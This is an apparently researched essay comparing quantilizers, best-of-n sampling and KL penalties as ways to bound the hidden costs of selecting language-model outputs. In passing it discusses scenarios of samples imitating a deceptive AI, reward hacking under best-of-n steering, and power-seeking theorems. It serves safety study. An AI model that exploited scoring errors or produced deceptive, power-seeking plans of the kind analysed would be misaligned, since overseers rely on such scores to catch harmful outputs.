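### The same bound, but different outputs

A 1/n-quantilizer returns only outputs in the top 1/n and raises their probabilities by the same factor. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by n × u^(n−1), where u is the output's quantile. This factor rises smoothly with u, so best-of-n favours the best outputs even within the top 1/n, but it sometimes returns one from below the top 1/n. For n = 16, this happens when all 16 draws fall outside the top sixteenth, which has probability (15/16)^16, or about 36%.

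The following table compares best-of-16 with three quantilizers, assuming continuous scores. A q-quantilizer has a mean quantile of 1 − q/2 and a KL divergence of log(1/q).

| Procedure | Mean quantile | KL divergence | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 16 |
| 1/16-quantilizer | 0.969 | 2.77 | 16 |
| Quantilizer with the same mean quantile as best-of-16 | 0.941 | 2.14 | 8.5 |
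| Quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-16 | 0.920 | 1.84 | 6.3 |

At a multiplier of 16, the quantilizer has a higher mean quantile than best-of-16, as Taylor's theorem requires. A multiplier of 8.5 is enough to match best-of-16's mean quantile. For any n, the matching quantilizer has a multiplier of (n + 1)/2, so unless n is small, best-of-n allows nearly twice as much hidden cost in the worst case for the same mean quantile. But at a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, best-of-16 has the higher mean quantile, because best-of-n comes very close to the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence.

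Which procedure is better therefore depends on whether the multiplier or the KL divergence is held fixed. The multiplier is the natural choice if the concern is a rare disaster that could be anywhere among the outputs. KL divergence makes more sense if the aim is to preserve the model's general behaviour and no single output is very harmful.

The comparison changes a little if success is measured by average score. If scores are normally distributed, the winner of best-of-16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A quantilizer needs a multiplier of about 10 to match this, rather than 8.5, because the average score depends more on outputs at the very top. In the earlier example with k = 0.005, the best guarantee for best-of-n is 0.86, at n = 13, compared with 0.90 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

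These are worst-case guarantees. The harm that actually occurs depends on where the costly outputs are in the ranking:

| Costly outputs | Base distribution | Best-of-16 | 1/16-quantilizer | Quantilizer with multiplier 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% by score | 1% | 14.9% | 16% | 8.5% |
| Between quantiles 0.90 and 0.9375 | 3.75% | 17.1% | 0% | 31.9% |
| 1% of outputs, spread evenly | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

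The weaker quantilizer returns fewer costly outputs than best-of-16 in the first row but nearly twice as many in the second. Its advantage is that its probability of returning a costly output can never be more than 8.5 times the base probability.

### Picking from the top k of N draws

Running an exact quantilizer requires knowing the score at the cutoff. Given that score, a program can draw completions until one reaches it. Beirami and colleagues compared this threshold method with best-of-n. It takes a 1/16-quantilizer 16 draws on average, the same number as best-of-16, but about 4.5% of the time it takes more than 48. The cutoff also differs from prompt to prompt, and estimating it requires samples too.

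A simpler approximation is to draw N completions, rank them, and pick one at random from the top k. Each draw produces a particular output with some base probability p and, if it does, has at most a 1/k chance of being picked. The chance of returning that output is therefore at most N × p/k over all N draws, so the multiplier is at most N/k. Best-of-n is the case where k = 1.

The multiplier limit in each row below is 16, and more draws bring the procedure closer to an exact quantilizer:

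| Procedure | Mean quantile | Chance of an output from outside the top 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 0.941 | 36% |
| Random pick from the top 2 of 32 | 0.955 | 26% |
| Random pick from the top 4 of 64 | 0.962 | 19% |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 160 | 0.966 | 12% |
| Exact 1/16-quantilizer | 0.969 | 0% |

The remaining errors occur because the number of draws that land in the top sixteenth varies. Of 160 draws, 10 land there on average, but sometimes only 6 do, and the top 10 then include 4 completions from below the cutoff. The chance of returning one of these falls roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so halving it takes about four times as many draws. The cost bound holds at every k, even when the approximation is poor.

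Using ten times as many draws raises the mean quantile from 0.941 to 0.966 for the same bound. With the same 160 draws, best-of-160 has a mean quantile of 0.994 but a multiplier of 160. A person can therefore use the extra draws either to choose more evenly among good outputs or to select more strongly for the score.

A quantilizer's selection step is practical, at least for moderate q, because anyone who can sample and score completions can pick from the top k. The wiki page *Quantilization* describes a quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which is too pessimistic about this step. Sampling becomes impractical when q is tiny. With k = 10 and q equal to one in a million, it would take 10 million draws.

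### Is a KL penalty a form of quantilization?

Some people argue that developers already use something like quantilization when they add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. Both methods start from a distribution that produces reasonable outputs and limit how far optimisation can move from it. Their purposes also overlap. Sessa and colleagues say the penalty reduces both the loss of earlier abilities and the exploitation of flaws in the reward model.

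The KL penalty gives the same bound when the scores are log quantiles, as in variational best-of-n. The ideal solution is then the best-of-n distribution, which has a multiplier of at most n. The bound holds because a log quantile can never exceed zero, which limits the advantage any output can gain. With other scores, the ideal solution can have a far larger multiplier.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible outputs, which have base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In the table below, the KL-penalised solution has the same KL divergence as best-of-4:

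| Procedure | Probabilities, from worst to best | Mean score | KL divergence | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 75%, 20%, 5% | 0.086 | 0 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 | 32%, 50%, 19% | 0.239 | 0.42 | 3.7 |
| 1/4-quantilizer | 0%, 80%, 20% | 0.295 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Ideal KL-penalised solution | 47%, 19%, 34% | 0.318 | 0.42 | 6.8 |

Best-of-4 achieves only about two-thirds of the gain in mean score that its KL divergence allows, a much smaller share than when scores are normally distributed. It uses only the order of the scores, so it ignores the large gap between the best output and the second best. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that ordinary best-of-n stays well short of the ideal trade-off in this example until n is about 50, while soft selection can come close to the ideal. The ideal solution raises the mean score by making the best output 6.8 times as likely.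 If that output has a hidden cost, the expected cost from it also rises 6.8-fold.

Huang and colleagues point out that the ideal KL-penalised solution can multiply an output's probability by a factor exponential in the highest score divided by β, the strength of the penalty. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the factor can approach e^10, or about 22,000. The target distribution of their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies it by at most 1 + 1/0.1, or 11. In this respect, InferenceTimePessimism is closer to a quantilizer than the KL-penalised solution is.

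A limit on the multiplier also limits the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the multiplier. If no output becomes more than t times as likely, the KL divergence can't exceed log t. But a limit on the KL divergence doesn't impose the same limit on the multiplier. With a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, the same as for best-of-16, a policy could return a one-in-a-million output 16.5% of the time, while best-of-16 itself returns it at most 0.0016% of the time. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that very small but well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

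KL divergence does bound expected hidden cost if extreme costs are sufficiently rare. For any positive number b:

expected cost ≤ b × [KL divergence + log(base average of e^(cost/b))]

Suppose that costs in the base distribution follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, and with the best choice of b, the KL bound guarantees an expected cost of at most about 4.3. The multiplier bound is weaker here, guaranteeing only an expected cost of at most 16. But if a disaster has an enormous cost and a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, e^(cost/b) is so large that the KL bound is nearly useless, while the multiplier bound still limits the disaster's probability to 16 in a million.

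The KL penalty also does less to limit errors in the score when those errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues consider training with a fixed limit on KL divergence, or with a penalty that adjusts to reach a chosen divergence. If the policy then raises its expected score without raising its KL divergence, it exploits errors more severely, while either exploiting them less often or giving worse answers the rest of the time. Kwa and colleagues are less pessimistic about a penalty of fixed strength, because they think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might still improve true quality.

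The results on long outputs don't remove the difference between the two methods. Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n and ideal KL-penalised reinforcement learning become similar per token, but the proof covers only typical outputs. They conjecture that atypical outputs also behave alike, and a hidden cost may come entirely from those.

Finally, the limit depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference. Developers may train a model in several stages and, in each one, measure the KL divergence from the model that the previous stage produced. The total change can then be large even if the change in each stage is small. For example, if each of four stages could make an output at most 16 times as likely, together they could make it 65,536 times as likely as it was under the original model.

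## Whether the quantilizer guarantee holds for a language model

Quantilizers and best-of-n both keep expected hidden cost within a known multiple of the base distribution's. This bound is useful for a language model only if the model's ordinary completions are fairly safe and a modest amount of selection gives good results. The proof also assumes that hidden costs are never negative, and it covers only a single choice.

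### Dangerous authors in the base distribution

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers a natural way to build a quantilizer, which is to train a model on human text, prompt it with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish some task, sample several plans and return the best. A single sample is roughly what a random good person would write, so it is very unlikely to lead to a takeover of the world. It is just as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because plans that do either are rare in the base distribution.

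Drawing more samples from a language model makes rarer plans more likely to appear. A rare plan might resemble a brilliant biologist's best work, or it might be what a deceptive AI would write while pretending to be that biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

The cost bound still holds if the language model sometimes imitates a deceptive AI, because the bound allows for harmful outputs ranking highest. If one completion in 10,000 is such an imitation, best-of-10 returns one at most 0.1% of the time.

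The risk from best-of-n depends on how common good plans are compared with dangerous plans that look good. If one plan in 100 is excellent and one in 10,000 is deceptive, best-of-100 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one excellent plan and at most a 1% chance of returning a deceptive one. If excellent plans are as rare as deceptive ones, drawing enough samples to find an excellent plan will probably produce a deceptive one too. Jermyn's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that very few people could do.

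A commenter on Jermyn's post argues that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, not to make generative models themselves safer. This applies when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. The commenter expects the statistical trade-off to matter less than unsafe training data. This is a fair defence of the original proposal, but developers would still have to show that their base distribution is safe.

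Another commenter suggests asking only for fairly good work and training the model on its own outputs, so that its standard for fairly good work rises over time. Jermyn prefers this to asking directly for superhuman work, but thinks there could be a continuous path from an ordinary person to a very dangerous model. The multipliers would also accumulate with each round of training, as they can when developers train a model in several stages with a KL penalty.

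Sampling can show that harm is uncommon, but showing that it is extremely rare takes a huge number of samples. If 10,000 random completions contain no harmful ones, the harm rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A 0.01-quantilizer could then still cause harm up to 3% of the time. To be equally confident that best-of-16 causes harm less than once in a million uses, one would need about 48 million harmless samples. The people checking the samples would also have to recognise harm, and they might miss a deceptive plan.

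### What the prompt has already selected

Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, raises a different objection about GPT-3. Since the model generates human-like text, one can think of it as a quantilizer over human text. Its q is the probability that a person would write the prompt, which is very low, so any guarantee is very weak.

The reasoning follows from the definition of conditional probability:

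p(completion | prompt) = p(prompt and completion) / p(prompt)

If a prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in human text, conditioning on it can make a particular text a billion times as likely. Best-of-16 can multiply that by 16. Even if only one human text in a trillion were disastrous, the combined bound of 16 billion would allow a disaster 1.6% of the time. Realistic prompts are much less probable than one in a billion, since 20 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 10% already give 1 in 10²⁰.

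Carey's objection is right about what the general safety of human writing can guarantee, but much of a prompt's improbability is unrelated to danger. Changing the price of Maya's tickets from £7 to £7.43 makes the prompt far rarer without making the answers more harmful, yet the worst-case bound is the same as for an equally rare prompt that asks for a weapon.

Using the completions to the actual prompt as the base distribution avoids the problem. The multiplier of best-of-16 is then 16 again, but the evidence of safety must come from that prompt or similar ones. The same applies to fine-tuning and sampling settings. In the earlier example with three tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the probability of the least likely token. A text that takes such a token at 20 steps becomes about two million times as likely, before any selection.

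### When the score underrates some outputs

The simple form of the cost bound requires that no output be better than its score indicates. Real scores often violate this condition. For example, a verifier that gives a correct solution a score of 0.4 has underrated it, and the theory treats this as a hidden benefit.

Carey's theorems identify the best guarantee in several cases. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which scores are quantiles and the base distribution has an average hidden cost of at most 0.005:

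| Limits on hidden costs and benefits | Procedure with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden benefits | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.900 |
| Hidden benefits of at most 0.05 | Quantilizer with q = 0.33 | 0.718 |
| Hidden harms of at most 0.3, unlimited benefits | Maximiser | 0.700 |
| Hidden harms of at most 0.8, unlimited benefits | Imitation | 0.495 |
| No limit on either | Imitation | 0.495 |

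In the third row, the maximiser picks an output with a score of 1 and loses at most 0.3. In the fourth row, it could lose 0.8, so drawing one ordinary sample is better. Even small hidden benefits change which quantilizer is best: in the second row, it selects from the top third instead of the top tenth.

These results use the net average, in which hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms. In the earlier example, a 0.5-quantilizer lost 10 even though overestimates and underestimates averaged to zero. The bound holds again if it counts only overestimates. Half of the outputs in that example were overrated by 10, so the average overestimate across all outputs is 5, and dividing by 0.5 gives a bound of 10, which equals the loss. Ignoring underestimates is safe because they can only make the true quality higher than the score. This removes the need for a limit on hidden benefits, but it requires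 assuming that overestimates are small on average, which is a stronger assumption than a small net average.

A commenter on Jermyn's post writes that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of each action has no upper bound, and Jermyn doubts that useful bounds exist. Taylor's proof requires less than the commenter suggests, since only the average cost has to be finite. Suppose costs of 2, 4, 8 and so on have probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on. There is no largest cost, but the average is 3, so a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 30. The practical worry is still reasonable, because if most of the average comes from extremely rare disasters, it can't be measured with any realistic number of samples.

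The guarantee is easier to establish for answers to school mathematics problems than for a model that carries out plans in the world, where mistakes matter more. Both kinds of error are limited in the mathematics answers, and researchers can measure the average overestimate with an answer key. When a model carries out plans, a single output could do far more harm or good than anything in a test set.

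### Several choices in a row

Suppose a model works in five steps, and a program uses best-of-10 at each step. Each selection can make the chosen step up to 10 times as likely as it would be without selection, so the whole sequence can become up to 10⁵, or 100,000, times as likely.

For example, suppose a harmful plan needs one particular step at each of five stages, and the model proposes that step 5% of the time. Each step is fairly ordinary, but the base model completes the whole plan only about once in 3.2 million attempts. If the program draws ten samples at each stage and the scorer always ranks the harmful step highest, the chance that the ten include it is 40%, so the program completes the plan about 1% of the time.

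The program could instead draw ten complete five-step sequences and select once. This also generates 50 steps, but the multiplier is only 10, so the program returns the harmful plan at most once in 320,000 uses. However, the score rises less. If the steps have independent, normally distributed scores that add up, selecting at every step raises the total by 7.7 standard deviations of a single step's score, while selecting once raises it by 3.4.

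WebGPT ran 64 complete browsing sessions and then chose one, so its multiplier was 64, even though each session could include up to 100 actions. A system can do this when it can restart the task without consequences. An agent that sends emails or moves money can't try 64 versions and keep the best one unless it has a reliable simulation to try them in.

According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is less of a problem if the choices are independent and their harms add up. For example, using best-of-16 for a million unrelated questions causes at most 16 times the total hidden harm of answering each with one sample. Repetition is a more serious problem when earlier choices affect later ones, or when several individually harmless choices combine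 to do harm.

Quantilization can also be extended to sequential decisions by limiting how often the agent visits each state, instead of limiting each action. Suppose every state has an unknown, non-negative penalty, and a trusted policy has an average penalty of at most η. The extended quantilizer chooses the policy with the highest value of:

expected reward − η × largest ratio of (time in a state under the new policy / time in it under the trusted policy)

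This can give a much better bound if many routes lead to the same state. A robot might become 100,000 times as likely to take a particular route to a room but visit the room only twice as often. If the hidden penalty depends only on the room, the multiplier in the bound is 2. If the agent discounts future rewards by a fixed proportion per step, the best policy can be based on the current state alone, though it may still have to be random. A program can compute this policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

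This extension helps less with text generation. If the state is all the text so far, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the ratio is again the multiplier for the whole sequence. There are also far too many possible texts for the computation. To benefit from the extension, researchers would need a smaller description of the state that still includes everything relevant to harm.

### Is the gain worth the samples?

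A q-quantilizer moves log(1/q) nats from the base distribution and needs about 1/q samples. With q = 0.01, it moves 4.6 nats (6.6 bits) and needs about 100 samples. Jermyn considers this a small amount of optimisation for a lot of compute, and expects larger models with longer training to be more competitive.

A related argument treats a quantilizer as a perfect optimiser that can output only a few bits. In a fixed list of random samples from the base distribution, about one in every 1/q is in the top fraction q, so the optimiser needs only about log₂(1/q) bits to give the position of a good one. Best-of-64 works this way, since choosing one of 64 candidates takes 6 bits. Conversely, if every strategy that takes b bits to write has a base probability of at least about 2^−b, a quantilizer with q of about 2^−b does at least as well as the best of those strategies.

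Some people conclude that quantilizers add little to the older idea of making an AI safe by restricting its output. MIRI's researchers had already found that idea unsatisfactory because a short output can have large effects. For example, a few lines of code could start a much more powerful program.

However, the second half of the equivalence depends on a base distribution that gives every short program a substantial probability. A distribution based on ordinary human answers might give a short dangerous program a probability of one in a trillion, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then return it with a probability of at most one in ten billion. The argument also compares only the two systems' scores, but systems with the same score can have very different hidden costs, which quantilization is meant to limit.

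The number of bits is also a poor measure of practical value. On school mathematics, using a verifier to select among 100 solutions, which is 6.6 bits of selection, improved GPT-3 models about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. It helped this much because correct solutions were already fairly common in the base distribution. On a problem where one attempt in a million succeeds, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, which requires roughly a million samples and makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

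The earlier calculation of the best q also works for other values of k, the base distribution's average hidden cost. If scores are quantiles, the best q is √(2k), which guarantees a quality of 1 − √(2k). For k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.80, compared with 0.48 for a single draw. For k = 0.18, the best q is 0.6 and the guarantee is 0.40, compared with 0.32 for a single draw. At k = 0.5 or more, quantilizing guarantees no more than a single draw does.

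A reply to Jermyn suggests training a student model on the filtered outputs, which would avoid drawing many samples for each answer. The student would only approximate the quantilizer, though. Training might make some rare output far more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base model, so developers would have to measure the student's safety separately.

### Theorems about power-seeking

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) ask which decision procedures tend to keep their options open. In their example, the game character Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death ranks first in only two of the six possible orders, so a maximiser survives under the other four.

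Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure retargetable if, whenever its settings favour one set of outcomes, rearranging the settings can make it favour another set. If there are n separate ways to do this for each setting, and they never produce the same result twice, then at least n times as many arrangements favour the second set as favour the first. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because one can swap the utility of death with that of either fruit. They describe survival as seeking power because it leaves more outcomes available.

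Best-of-n and quantilizers fit this pattern if every outcome has the same base probability. Best-of-2 returns the top outcome with probability 5/9, so it favours death over the two fruits combined only when death ranks first. A 0.5-quantilizer returns the top outcome two-thirds of the time and the second a third of the time, so it also favours death only when death ranks first. Both therefore favour survival in four of the six orders, as the maximiser does, so their randomness doesn't remove the tendency.

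A language model's base distribution is far from uniform, though. Suppose power-seeking completions have a total base probability of 1 in 10,000. Best-of-16 returns one of them at most 0.16% of the time under any score, so no rearrangement of the scores can make it favour them. In general, a q-quantilizer can return outputs from a given set more than half of the time only if the set's total base probability is more than q/2. The theorem's condition fails here because the dangerous outputs are rare under the base distribution, which is also why the cost bound is useful.

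The theorems also establish less about real systems than the title might suggest. Even a procedure that ignores utility and picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random counts as retargetable, and it "seeks power" two-thirds of the time only because two of the outcomes involve survival. The theorems count possible settings without weighting them by how likely a developer is to choose each one. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The later theorem allows for this by counting only settings considered plausible, but applying it still requires showing that enough rearrangements remain.

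Turner and Tadepalli also warn that training a system on a reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue that reward. They treat it as speculative to infer from their theorems that future systems would take power from people. For a language model, the theorems are a reason to check whether the base distribution assigns substantial probability to power-seeking outputs, but they don't show that it does.

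### Experiments so far

The clearest direct tests of quantilization are three that Carey ran in 2019 on two games and a simulated robot. Carey played a car game to produce 901 demonstrations. Carey and a student volunteer recorded about 3,800 demonstrations of the robot hopping in around four hours, and 380 games of pinball came from a public collection. Carey then trained networks to imitate the demonstrations, using five random seeds for each network.

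The mixed results are weak evidence about the guarantee because of how the experiment was designed. The networks copied the top episodes one action at a time, so small errors at each step could lead to states that no demonstration contained. In the hopping task, the program used the average of the movements that the network predicted for each joint instead of sampling an action. If half of the good demonstrations bend a joint and the other half straighten it, the average keeps it still, which none of them did. The multiplier bound doesn't cover an action that the base distribution never produces.

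No published work appears to have tested quantilization itself on a language model as of November 2026. The closest work is on soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues tested in one experiment on 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. But soft best-of-n favors higher-scoring responses even among the top candidates, whereas a quantilizer ignores differences in score above its cutoff.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies soft selection to models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidates grew, ordinary best-of-n increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. The soft-selection experiment used 75 candidates and 600 episodes per setting. Repeated choices are a particular concern for such systems because selecting among 75 candidates at two successive steps can make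 a pair of actions up to 5,625 times as likely as under the original model.

Researchers could test the guarantee directly on language models with existing methods. With 12,600 scored responses per prompt, they could compare best-of-126 with a random pick from the top 100, since both have a multiplier of at most 126. They could also compare it with a random pick from the top 200, which has almost the same mean quantile but half the multiplier. If the proxy's worst mistakes made up the top 0.1% of responses, best-of-126 would return one about 12% of the time, a pick from the top 100 about 13%, and a pick from the top 200 about 6%.
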